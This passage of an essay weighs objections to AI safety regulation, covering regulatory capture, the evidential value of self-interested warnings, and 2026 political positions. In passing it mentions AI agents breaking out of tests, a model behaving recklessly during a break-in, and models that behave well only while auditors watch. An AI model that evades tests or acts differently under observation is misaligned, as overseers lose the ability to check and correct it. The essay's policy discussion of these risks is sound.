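The third reason is that, if these plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb". This argument has some merit, because a company that seeks friendly regulation by telling voters its product might kill them takes a large risk. It can't control what they will ask for next. Senator Sanders, for example, asked for a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic also says it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which puts a company in a race at a disadvantage.

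This is the weakest of the three arguments. Companies do foolish things, and a plan can look foolish to an outsider and still work. Anthropic's flotation suggests that dire warnings and commercial success can go together. The argument also addresses a deliberate plot, whereas the more believable worry is opportunism, in which executives who are sincerely afraid support whichever safety rules hurt them least, without anyone having planned it.

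Together, Alexander's arguments seem to refute the claim that the warnings are fake. They are much weaker against the charge that companies want the wrong rules, because people can sincerely support rules that serve commercial interests, as Yandle's Baptists did.

(Some of the people who complain of capture have interests of their own. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes a move in which an industry cries "regulatory capture" in order to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of corporate accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun.)

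### What a motive proves

Most people would trust a warning less if it came from somebody who profits from it. How much less depends on how often that person would give the warning if there were no danger.

Suppose 10 of 100 technologies are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 10% before a company says anything. If the company warns the public about 90% of the dangerous ones, it gives 9 true warnings. If it also warns about 10% of the 90 safe ones, it gives 9 false warnings. Half of its 18 warnings are true, so hearing one should raise your estimate from 10% to 50%.

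Now suppose that the company profits from fear and warns about 60% of the safe ones. It gives 54 false warnings along with the 9 true ones, and 9 out of 63 is about 14%. The profit motive has destroyed most of the value of the warning, but 14% is still higher than 10%. The general formula, where f is the chance of a warning when there is no danger, is

probability of danger after a warning = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9 × f)

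The warning stops being evidence of danger only when f reaches 90%, because the company would then be just as likely to warn whether the danger was real or not. Even then the estimate stays at 10%. A warning would lower the estimate only if the company warned more often about safe products than about dangerous ones, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that.

An independent warning can raise the estimate a great deal. Suppose the self-interested company's warning has brought your estimate to 14%, and then an expert with nothing to gain gives the same warning. If that expert warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones, your estimate rises to 60%. An expert who only repeats what the company said would not change it. This is why Alexander's first argument is stronger than his third, and why Townhall's point about shared donors would matter if it were right.

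Because f includes honest mistakes as well as lies, sincerity alone isn't a reason to put it near zero. A researcher who has worried about AI for 13 years may see danger where there isn't any, even with no money at stake. Amodei's record makes it unlikely that he is lying, but we can't infer from it how often people like him are wrong.

The same reasoning applies to denials. Suppose a company selling AI chips would call 95% of safe technologies safe and, because it wants to keep selling, would say the same of 60% of dangerous ones. If you thought a technology had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the company's denial should lower your estimate only to about 6.6%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often chief executives warn or reassure falsely. But anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount Jensen Huang's reassurance, since Huang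 made his fortune selling chips.

The calculation also covers only whether the danger exists. A company's motive is less useful for judging a bill, because the text is public. Anyone can check whether it exempts small firms, who pays the evaluators, and whether open-weight developers could comply. Those provisions will have the same effects whatever Amodei's or Altman's reasons for requesting them.

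## Which objections can be held together without contradiction

Someone who says that AI is harmless, that it won't kill everyone and that safety rules favor OpenAI could be right about all three. Supporters of regulation sometimes accuse such people of contradicting themselves. Any contradiction is usually between the reasons people give for the objections, not the objections themselves.

### The eight combinations

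Suppose that a person either accepts or rejects each objection. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

| AI cannot cause serious harm | Extinction is not a credible risk | Safety rules serve the companies | The resulting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | AI is fairly harmless, and the rules are a favour to large firms |
| Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | AI is fairly harmless, and the rules are unnecessary but not a favour to anyone |
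| Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Inconsistent |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Inconsistent |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | AI could cause disasters short of extinction, and the rules favour large firms |
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | AI could cause disasters short of extinction, and the rules don't favour large firms |
| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | AI could kill everyone, and the rules favour large firms |
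| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | AI could kill everyone, and the rules don't favour large firms |

In the two inconsistent combinations, a person denies that AI could cause serious harm but accepts that it could cause extinction. Anything that could kill eight billion people could also kill 51, enough to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. But something that could kill 51 people couldn't necessarily kill everyone, so an AI attack that killed thousands would refute the objection about serious harm but not the one about extinction.

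A person can consistently believe that AI can't do serious harm and that it poses an existential risk if the two claims are about different years. For example, they might think AI can't do serious harm before 2030 but could cause extinction by 2100. The beliefs are also consistent if the person fears a permanent loss of control in which everybody stays healthy and rich, which is an existential risk without serious harm or extinction.

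The objection that regulation protects large AI companies is compatible with any view of how dangerous AI is. Someone who fears extinction has more reason than most to resent a rule that protects OpenAI's market share and does little else.

People can also reject talk of extinction and still want more effective government, as Bode (2026) does in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He calls the prospect of extinction by software "completely unsubstantiated", but thinks criminals could use AI agents to develop bioweapons or take apart an energy grid. His main complaint is that the regulators who should protect the public no longer function.

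### Conflicts among the reasons

Alexander notes that different critics attribute different motives to AI companies. Two critics who contradict each other haven't made a mistake in logic, but one person who gives both of their reasons has.

A person can consistently believe that AI is too weak to matter and that warnings about it help sell it by making it seem impressive, because a sale depends on what the buyer believes. In Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, John Thickstun of Cornell University says that OpenAI's explicit message is that its technology is dangerous, while its implicit message is that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". That implicit message could persuade investors even if the technology were weak.

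A more careful wording is that AI is weak but the warnings persuade people that it is strong. This is consistent but implies that customers will eventually find out. A business that has paid for a useless tool for two years should stop paying, so the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue counts against this version.

Critics can also remove the conflict by arguing that AI is dangerous because it does its job badly. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* rejects a journalist's division between people who think AI is "real and dangerous" and people who think it's "fake and sucks", and argues that AI can both suck and be dangerous. *The AI Con*, a book whose jacket treats fears of an AI takeover as a symptom of corporate hype, also describes products already in use as "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". A hospital program that misses most cases of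 sepsis, for example, is dangerous because it works badly. But someone who argues this way can't easily also claim that AI is incapable of serious harm, since a hospital or a power company might rely on a bad system.

(People sometimes see a conflict between a danger being real and a warning about it being a sales pitch, but there isn't one. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answers that the two are "not mutually exclusive". A report quoted in *Moderate apocalypses*, a MetaFilter discussion, makes the same point about OpenAI, whose talk of risk serves its marketing whether or not its staff believe it. Sam Altman himself accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April while granting that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, according to Neowin's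 *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.)

Serazio's own research complicates the idea that fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, the products organise book clubs and help with eulogies. If fear does sell AI, it probably works more on investors and governments than on households.

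People can also object that companies both exaggerate the danger of AI and hide it, as long as they mean different dangers. A company has reason to play up a future superintelligence, because the warning makes it look important and nobody can sue it over a machine that doesn't exist. It also has reason to hide a security failure from last month, since admitting to it would look careless and may well get it sued.

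Coverage of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a single story could both exaggerate a model's independence and leave out what the company had done. 24sata's *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, a Croatian account of an analysis in the *Guardian*, reports that news coverage gave the impression of a model that had run wild. Researchers later found that OpenAI had turned off the model's safety mechanisms, set it impossible tasks and run it 1,200 times. However, OpenAI had let outside researchers investigate, which a company determined to hide its mistakes wouldn't have done.

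The claims that a company overstates a danger and that it understates it still conflict if both refer to the same danger and the same audience. For example, a company can't publicly both overstate and understate how often its agents break out of tests.

The hardest pair of objections to reconcile is that rules would cripple the leading firms and that rules would enrich them. Suppose a rule costs a leading firm $100 million a year but drives out a rival, whose customers then bring the firm $300 million a year in profit. The firm ends up $200 million a year better off. A rule can therefore be expensive for the leading firms and still enrich them, but it can't enrich them and cripple them too. Someone who wants to keep the word "cripple" has to apply it to other firms or other rules, for example by saying that licensing would cripple start-ups and enrich OpenAI, or that licensing would enrich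 OpenAI and a ban would cripple it.

A slowdown could both reduce what companies build and increase their profits. Raphael Kahan, an Israeli journalist, argues in *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף* (2026) that the dangers are real, but the companies calling for a slowdown are burning cash, under pressure from investors, and threatened by open-source models. Each company may be spending billions on training mainly because its rivals are, and an agreement to slow down would let them all spend less.

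The objections that safety rules would cripple leading firms and that they would shut out rivals both depend on what the rules cost. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier essay in which Alexander estimated that safety regulation would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. That is far too little to cripple a leading firm, and too little to stop a rival that could otherwise afford to train the model. If the estimate is right, both objections are weak against any rule whose only burden is financial.

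In the same essay, Alexander accuses some critics of another inconsistency. They oppose safety rules because America might fall behind China, yet they support selling advanced chips to China. They could reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. That would make their view consistent, but they would then have to show that the dependence is worth more than the computing power China gains, which isn't obvious.

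### Arguing in the alternative

A person can say "AI is not dangerous, and even if it were, these rules would not help" without contradiction, though it can sound evasive. The second objection supposes only for the sake of argument that AI is dangerous, and claims that the case for the rules would still fail. Lawyers call this arguing in the alternative.

In American federal courts, Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party state as many separate claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". In *Savage v. Secure First Credit Union* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court overruled a judge who had not let a plaintiff do this. The court quoted a legal treatise explaining that inconsistent claims aren't necessarily dishonest, because a party may be genuinely unsure of the facts.

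Sigmund Freud's story of the borrowed kettle, which Futility Closet's *Kettle Logic* (2022) retells from *The Interpretation of Dreams*, is only superficially similar. A man's neighbour accuses him of returning a kettle damaged. The man says that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Freud remarks that if even one of these defences is valid, the man must be acquitted.

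Each excuse would clear him, but he presents all of them as fact, and they can't all be true. He could only offer them as alternatives. Arguing in the alternative makes sense for someone who is unsure of the facts, but he knows whether he borrowed a kettle.

Most people who argue about AI are unsure of the facts, so they may reasonably prepare a reply for each way the facts could turn out. An AI company has less excuse for doing this about what its own tests found. A critic can also make objections that contradict each other, as the man in the kettle story does, for example by asserting both that AI is only a fancy autocomplete and that any pause would hand China the technology that will decide the century.

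A person can say without contradiction that AI is harmless and that, even if it were dangerous, the rules wouldn't help. The second objection then needs an argument that still works if AI is dangerous. One such argument, whether or not it's true, is that auditors can't detect a model that behaves well only while they watch. Saying that audits are a waste of money because there is nothing to find doesn't work, since it assumes again that AI is harmless.

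*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes the writer Cal Newport using the same form of argument against the companies. If they believe their warnings, he argues, they should stop bringing the future they warn about closer and lobby to make their competitors stop, and anything less would be "monstrous". If they don't believe them, they are spreading doom for other reasons, such as making their technology seem more powerful before going public. Newport doesn't contradict himself, because he never claims that both are true. But he leaves out the possibility that a company believes its warnings and also believes that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead.

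The economist Albert Hirschman found this habit of switching between arguments in much older disputes. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* sorts arguments against reform into claims that it will backfire ("perversity"), achieve nothing ("futility") or endanger something valuable ("jeopardy"). The blog Waggish describes futility as a common fallback for people whose other arguments have failed, and relays Hirschman's observation that people often switch between arguments even when the result is incoherent.

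Hirschman thought perversity and futility contradicted each other, but a reviewer in the magazine Chronicles was not entirely convinced, and those doubts seem justified. A licensing law can't both have no effect and do harm, but someone unsure which will happen can say that it will do nothing at best and harm at worst. Mises Review adds that almost any argument against a proposal whose aims you accept must take one of Hirschman's forms, so recognising the form doesn't tell you whether the argument is right.

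### Why 80% is not the strength of the case

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI cannot do serious harm and a 60% chance that extinction from AI is not a credible risk. The 60% includes the 20%, because AI that can't do serious harm can't cause extinction. Suppose you also think there is a 50% chance that the rules serve the companies, whether or not AI is dangerous.

All three objections fail only if the risk of extinction is credible (40%) and the rules don't serve the companies (50%). The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so there is an 80% chance that at least one objection is true. This figure doesn't measure the strength of the case against regulation.

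But most of that 80% consists of situations in which AI is dangerous:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI cannot do serious harm, and the rules serve the companies | 10% |
| AI cannot do serious harm, and the rules don't serve the companies | 10% |
| Serious harm is possible, extinction is not credible, and the rules serve the companies | 20% |
| Serious harm is possible, extinction is not credible, and the rules don't serve the companies | 20% |
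| Extinction is credible, and the rules serve the companies | 20% |
| Extinction is credible, and the rules don't serve the companies | 20% |

Of the 80% probability that at least one objection is true, 60 percentage points cover cases where AI can do serious harm. In 20 of those 60, extinction isn't credible and the rules don't favour anyone, but AI could still cause a disastrous cyberattack, for example. An incident-reporting law would make sense in those cases, even though one of the objections is correct.

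A court will accept a set of alternative defences if any one of them is sufficient on its own. The objections to regulation are not each enough to defeat every rule, so the 80% does not measure the strength of the case against regulation.

You could also raise the figure by adding more objections. A fourth with an independent 50% chance of being true would raise it to 90%, and a fifth like it would raise it to 95%, even if both were about something trivial, such as the colour of the forms.

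The 80% also assumes that the rules are equally likely to serve the companies whether or not AI is dangerous. If the rules served the companies only when extinction isn't credible, the chance that at least one objection is true would fall to 60%. If the two objections overlapped as little as these percentages allow, it would be 100%. The probability you give each objection separately would be the same in all three cases.

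It's more useful to ask what would defeat a particular rule. A reporting requirement for cyberattacks has no purpose if AI cannot do serious harm, so the chance that it has one is 80%. If you think a rule is worthless whenever it serves the companies, the chance falls to 40%. But if Congress can write the rule so that the companies gain nothing from it, the chance returns to 80%. For a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is mainly about extinction, the chance starts at 40% before considering who profits.

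These figures still don't settle whether to pass the rule, because that depends on its cost and on how much harm it would prevent. People sensibly buy smoke alarms for houses that will probably never burn. (A 40% chance that extinction is a credible risk is also not a 40% chance of extinction.)

The case for regulation isn't 20% strong either, because a rule could still be bad even if all three objections were false. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* takes the danger of extinction seriously but still expects regulation to make it worse. In its fictional conversation, one character is surprised that an agency created to reduce the risk scarcely restricted some organisations' access to computing power. The other tells him not to expect coherent aims from an agency created by a coalition with incompatible goals. The story isn't evidence, but it illustrates how rules can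 fail whether or not the danger is real.

### Which objection bears on which rule

Suspicion of regulatory capture can be a reason for stricter rules. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, says the companies haven't been asking for more oversight by government agencies, but want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát*. Someone who shares his concern could reasonably demand evaluators whom the government selects and pays. (Stosz was speaking in September, and Amodei's November proposal answers part of the complaint.)

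The table shows how much each objection, if it were true, would weaken the main kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | If AI cannot cause serious harm | If extinction is not credible | If companies would shape the rule to suit themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and published safety plans | Removes most of the purpose | Hardly matters, because cyberattacks are reason enough | Weak objection if small firms are exempt |
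| Mandatory tests and outside audits | Removes most of the purpose | Hardly matters, for the same reason | Depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and may favour a stricter version |
| Licensing before release | Removes the purpose | Weakens the case, though biological and cyber risks remain | Strong objection, because a licence can keep rivals out |
| An agreed slowdown | Removes the purpose | Weakens the case considerably, though defenders would still gain time for repairs | Strong objection, because the agreement could work like a cartel |
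| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Removes the purpose | Removes most of the purpose, unless the fear is a permanent loss of control | Unclear, because a ban would stop the leading firms' research but could protect their current products |

The objection that AI cannot cause serious harm is the most powerful of the three, because if it is true, hardly any of these rules is worth having. It is also the hardest to defend, because it must hold for both cyberattacks and biological threats, whether deliberate or accidental. Doubt about extinction is much easier to defend, but it mainly weakens the case for the slowdown and the ban.

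## How politicians, investors and critics combine the objections

In 2026, very few prominent opponents of AI safety regulation claimed that AI cannot cause serious harm. Most accepted that AI poses some danger, doubted or ignored the risk of extinction, and argued mainly about who would gain from the rules. Many added that China would benefit if America held back.

### Trump and the hoax

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that an AI takeover, the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad" were a "HOAX", according to International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. Taken literally, that last phrase denies serious harm as well as extinction. But he contradicted this the same day. Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, quotes another post in which Trump credits his administration with stopping AI "people" from doing bad things, which implies that at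 least some of the dangers were real. He also phoned Jensen Huang on stage that day and told him that "we have to be a little bit careful".

He would be consistent if he meant that a takeover is a hoax but misuse is real, and that a president can deal with misuse case by case. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That implies presidential discretion instead of law, which fits the unenforceable accord he signed two weeks later. But even a president who decides case by case would benefit from an incident-reporting law, because he can act only on what he knows, and OpenAI's part in the July break-in came out only later.

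Trump also suspects the motives behind the warnings, but his complaint is different from regulatory capture. He said Amodei was "pretending" to be an angel, and named "political people, and also China" as the ones who gain from the warnings.

### David Sacks, from 2025 to 2026

Sacks's position is more careful. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence and had an agenda, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. In October, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he described that agenda as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he blamed for state laws that hurt start-ups, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic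 and the White House over AI regulation* (2025). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this argument was convenient for the White House and judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He said it would really be a government agency that approved models before release, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

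His fullest statement is a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall (2026) reproduces. In it, he answers Amodei's call to pace the frontier with "go ahead" and makes several separate claims.

The first claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow its development by themselves. That is true only if no other company is close behind. In November, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models and said that one of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, a third company could take their place fairly quickly.

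Sacks then grants that the danger may be real. He writes that he doesn't see what the companies see in the lab, and that he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models are scary enough. This leaves the judgement to companies he accuses of exaggerating. His admission is also a good argument for disclosure rules, since he helps lead the president's council of science advisers and still can't see the evidence.

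Next, Sacks tells the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". But near the end he tells them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is to "agree not to build it". An agreement between two firms with a duopoly is the kind that worries antitrust lawyers. Sacks avoids the contradiction if he means that each company should decide alone, but then the first to stop risks losing to the other.

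He also objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He says the companies face massive liability if their products enable "a truly damaging cyberattack", and that customers avoid unpredictable models, so caution is good business. Here he accepts that AI can cause serious harm and argues that the market will deal with it. Amodei's second essay answers the liability complaint, at least on paper, by saying that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

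The remaining claims are that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, that its evaluators shouldn't police competitors who aren't at the frontier, and that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Sacks concludes that the companies will earn goodwill if they slow down without asking for rules. If they don't, he says, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

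Anthropic did part of what he asked. It delayed the training of its next model, and by 30 November it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Sacks answered that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

Sacks had a new reason to object, and no longer argued that the companies refused to slow down on their own. In a passage that Hot Air reproduces, he said Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating a draft law that defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Today's frontier models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. A threshold as low as 10²⁵ is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. The number of start-ups the draft would cover depends on whether it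 also exempts firms with little revenue, as Illinois does.

So Sacks believes that serious harm is possible and that the rules would favour large firms. His view of existential risk is less clear. He has said that the evidence for the warnings is missing, but he apparently doesn't think loss of control is absurd. In a clip that circulated in December, he says his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to think it is free to reject human instructions, and he accuses Anthropic of heading that way.

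### Executives and investors against a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg doesn't rely on any of the three objections. He argues that companies already have enough reason to be careful. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same, because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". The delay is some evidence that a company will hold back a product that might hurt its own customers. It is much weaker evidence that a company will do so to protect outsiders, because it loses fewer sales when it harms people who aren't its customers. Huang similarly says that pausing and pacing are "all voluntary things they could do" if the companies feel out of control.

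Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes a more ideological argument. He says parts of the AI safety movement let hypothetical future catastrophes outweigh the burdens people bear today, and calls this thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". He suspects the movement of wanting authority over everyone else, whereas critics who warn of regulatory capture usually suspect companies of wanting profits.

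The investor Marc Andreessen describes a case in which the government starts the capture. Near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, he said officials had told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. His account, which PJ Media quotes, partly paraphrases the officials, and he isn't neutral, because his firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. But if he is right, the large companies' record of lobbying against regulation doesn't refute the charge of capture, because officials could create a protected cartel without the companies asking for one.

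Andreessen's super PAC, Leading the Future, supports "a smart national regulatory framework" that creates American jobs and wins the race against China, its spokesman Jesse Hunt says in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Such a framework could be stricter than today's state laws or much weaker. A weak one that overrode those laws would leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

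### Conservatives who distrust the messengers

James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center writes in The Blaze (2026) that "AI poses real risks," but he spends most of his article arguing that Americans should doubt the people who warn about them. He takes the 2026 break-ins seriously, including Anthropic's own finding that its models behaved recklessly, but treats them as engineering failures. He says companies should isolate their test environments, restrict access, improve monitoring and train models to respect boundaries when other safeguards fail. He opposes any mandatory pace for AI development and worries that an international regime would let foreign officials dictate what American AI may say.

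He wants policymakers to judge companies against those specific requirements, which they can do only if they find out about the failures. His position seems compatible with incident reports and perhaps audits, though he doesn't ask for either.

PJ Media also grants that AI has dangers and needs some regulation, but warns readers to "beware even more" a partnership between AI companies and Washington. It argues that Anthropic loses money and can't hold on to its customers. The law firm Latham & Watkins, for example, is building its own system from open-weight models on servers it owns. PJ Media reasons that a company in that position would want the government to protect it, since the market doesn't.

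*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, makes the most detailed case, using two historical parallels. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices high and applied his plan only to firms with at least 50 employees. Earlier, railway companies had lobbied for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the others. These are good replies to two common defences of Amodei's plan, because exempting small firms doesn't stop large ones from colluding and openness can help colluders monitor each other.

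But the article also predicts that the rules will "strangle new companies in the cradle". That doesn't fit well with the Swope parallel, because smaller companies could catch up if a slowdown applied only to the largest ones.

The article's most useful point is that restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hamper their victims. It reports that Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse the July break-in because their safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity, so the company used GLM, an open Chinese model. This is a reason to be careful about restricting what models may do, but it isn't an argument against auditing the companies that build them.

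Most of these commentators accept that AI could cause serious harm, but they distrust predictions that it will end the world, and they expect regulatory capture. They want to rely on existing liability rules, better engineering and strong open-weight competitors.

### The same suspicion on the left

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Sacks that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, but wants the opposite policy. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his fears come second to his ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

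Karpf concentrates on the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sit among a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that an evaluator who does the same work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator on equal pay will depend on the people who invested in Anthropic. He thinks the result will be something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who were supposed to check its books.

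He therefore wants government enforcement and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive. Noah (2026) takes the same side in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling Trump "a fool" for saying that no regulation is needed but arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

Government enforcement would give evaluators authority, but it wouldn't solve the pay problem, since few civil servants earn close to $400,000. Amodei has since contradicted Karpf's claim that he wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he would let the evaluators come directly from the government.

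It is unclear whether Anthropic will lobby for this. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that, in his view, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

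Sacks and Karpf both expect Anthropic to influence whoever monitors it. Sacks concludes that there should be no approval agency, while Karpf concludes that the monitors need legal powers. They disagree about whether a public agency is harder for a company to capture than evaluators it invites in, and examining Amodei's motives doesn't help answer that. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Supporters of legally binding oversight, such as Karpf, need to answer this complaint as much as Amodei does.

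### Sanders, Bannon and the alliance for regulation

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties while a handful of the richest people in the world made nearly all the decisions about AI.

Sanders and his congressional allies reject the two objections about danger and reverse the one about who profits, arguing that the companies profit from the lack of rules. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who released a video on the day of the forum, said technology investors backed Trump in return for "a free hand on AI policy". He called this an implicit deal. Such a deal is hard to prove or disprove, though the investors' donations and the administration's policy are both public.

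These politicians agree more on restricting AI development than on which rule to adopt. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Van Hollen asked Congress to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, which would make sense only if companies were still building models to test.

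Some safety researchers support a halt, the strictest policy of all, because they believe AI is very dangerous and fear that regulation would be captured by the companies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. They fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

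### Whether China would gain

On 14 September, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This argument assumes that AI is powerful enough to be worth winning, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is harmless. It is easily compatible with doubts about extinction and the charge of regulatory capture, which is probably why it so often appears alongside them.

Its best case starts with the fact that an American law would bind only American companies, whose lead is short. Amodei himself says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Hot Air adds that Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month of 2026, and that one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a five-stage road map towards AI that improves its own successors.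 When Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's proposed speed limit shows how much could be at stake. For 60 to 90 days at first, companies couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. Suppose that this delayed each American generation by the full 90 days while Chinese companies kept their pace. A six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The real loss should be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Chinese companies might slow down as well if they learn from American models. (Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of copying Claude.)

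Amodei replies that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills aimed at restraining China, one of them on chip security. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the fear is that China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

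The more ambitious reply is a verifiable agreement in which each country slows down only as long as the other does. America wouldn't have to trust China, and it could resume at full speed if it caught China cheating. thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters.

An agreement with China would be hard to verify. Hot Air says that no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its labs, and that control over Nvidia's chips is losing its value because there are other ways to get similar computing power. There is some evidence that China shares an interest in an agreement, since its own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, but the two sides would still have to work out how to inspect the data centres.

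These arguments are weak objections to incident reports or audits, which hardly slow research. Reaching superintelligence before China also doesn't address the worry that nobody could control it.

Senators heard a version of the argument in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in those years, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

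William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and spoke of preserving the American lead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." China also came up as a warning about regulation itself when Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, urged senators not to adopt its state-driven approach. Sam Altman raised a mild form of the capture objection when he asked that new laws not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers.

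Leach, whose main concern is the harm AI does now, finds it contradictory to call AI inevitable and also too fragile to regulate. The two claims are consistent if AI is inevitable somewhere in the world and only America's lead is fragile, as people who make the China argument claim. Her study shows which ideas came up and who voiced them, but it can't show that the witnesses changed any senator's mind, because many senators may have already held the same beliefs.

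### The midterm campaigns

The best-funded opponents of strict rules mostly kept their arguments out of the November 2026 elections. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future would advertise on subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. So the results are a weak test of the three objections.

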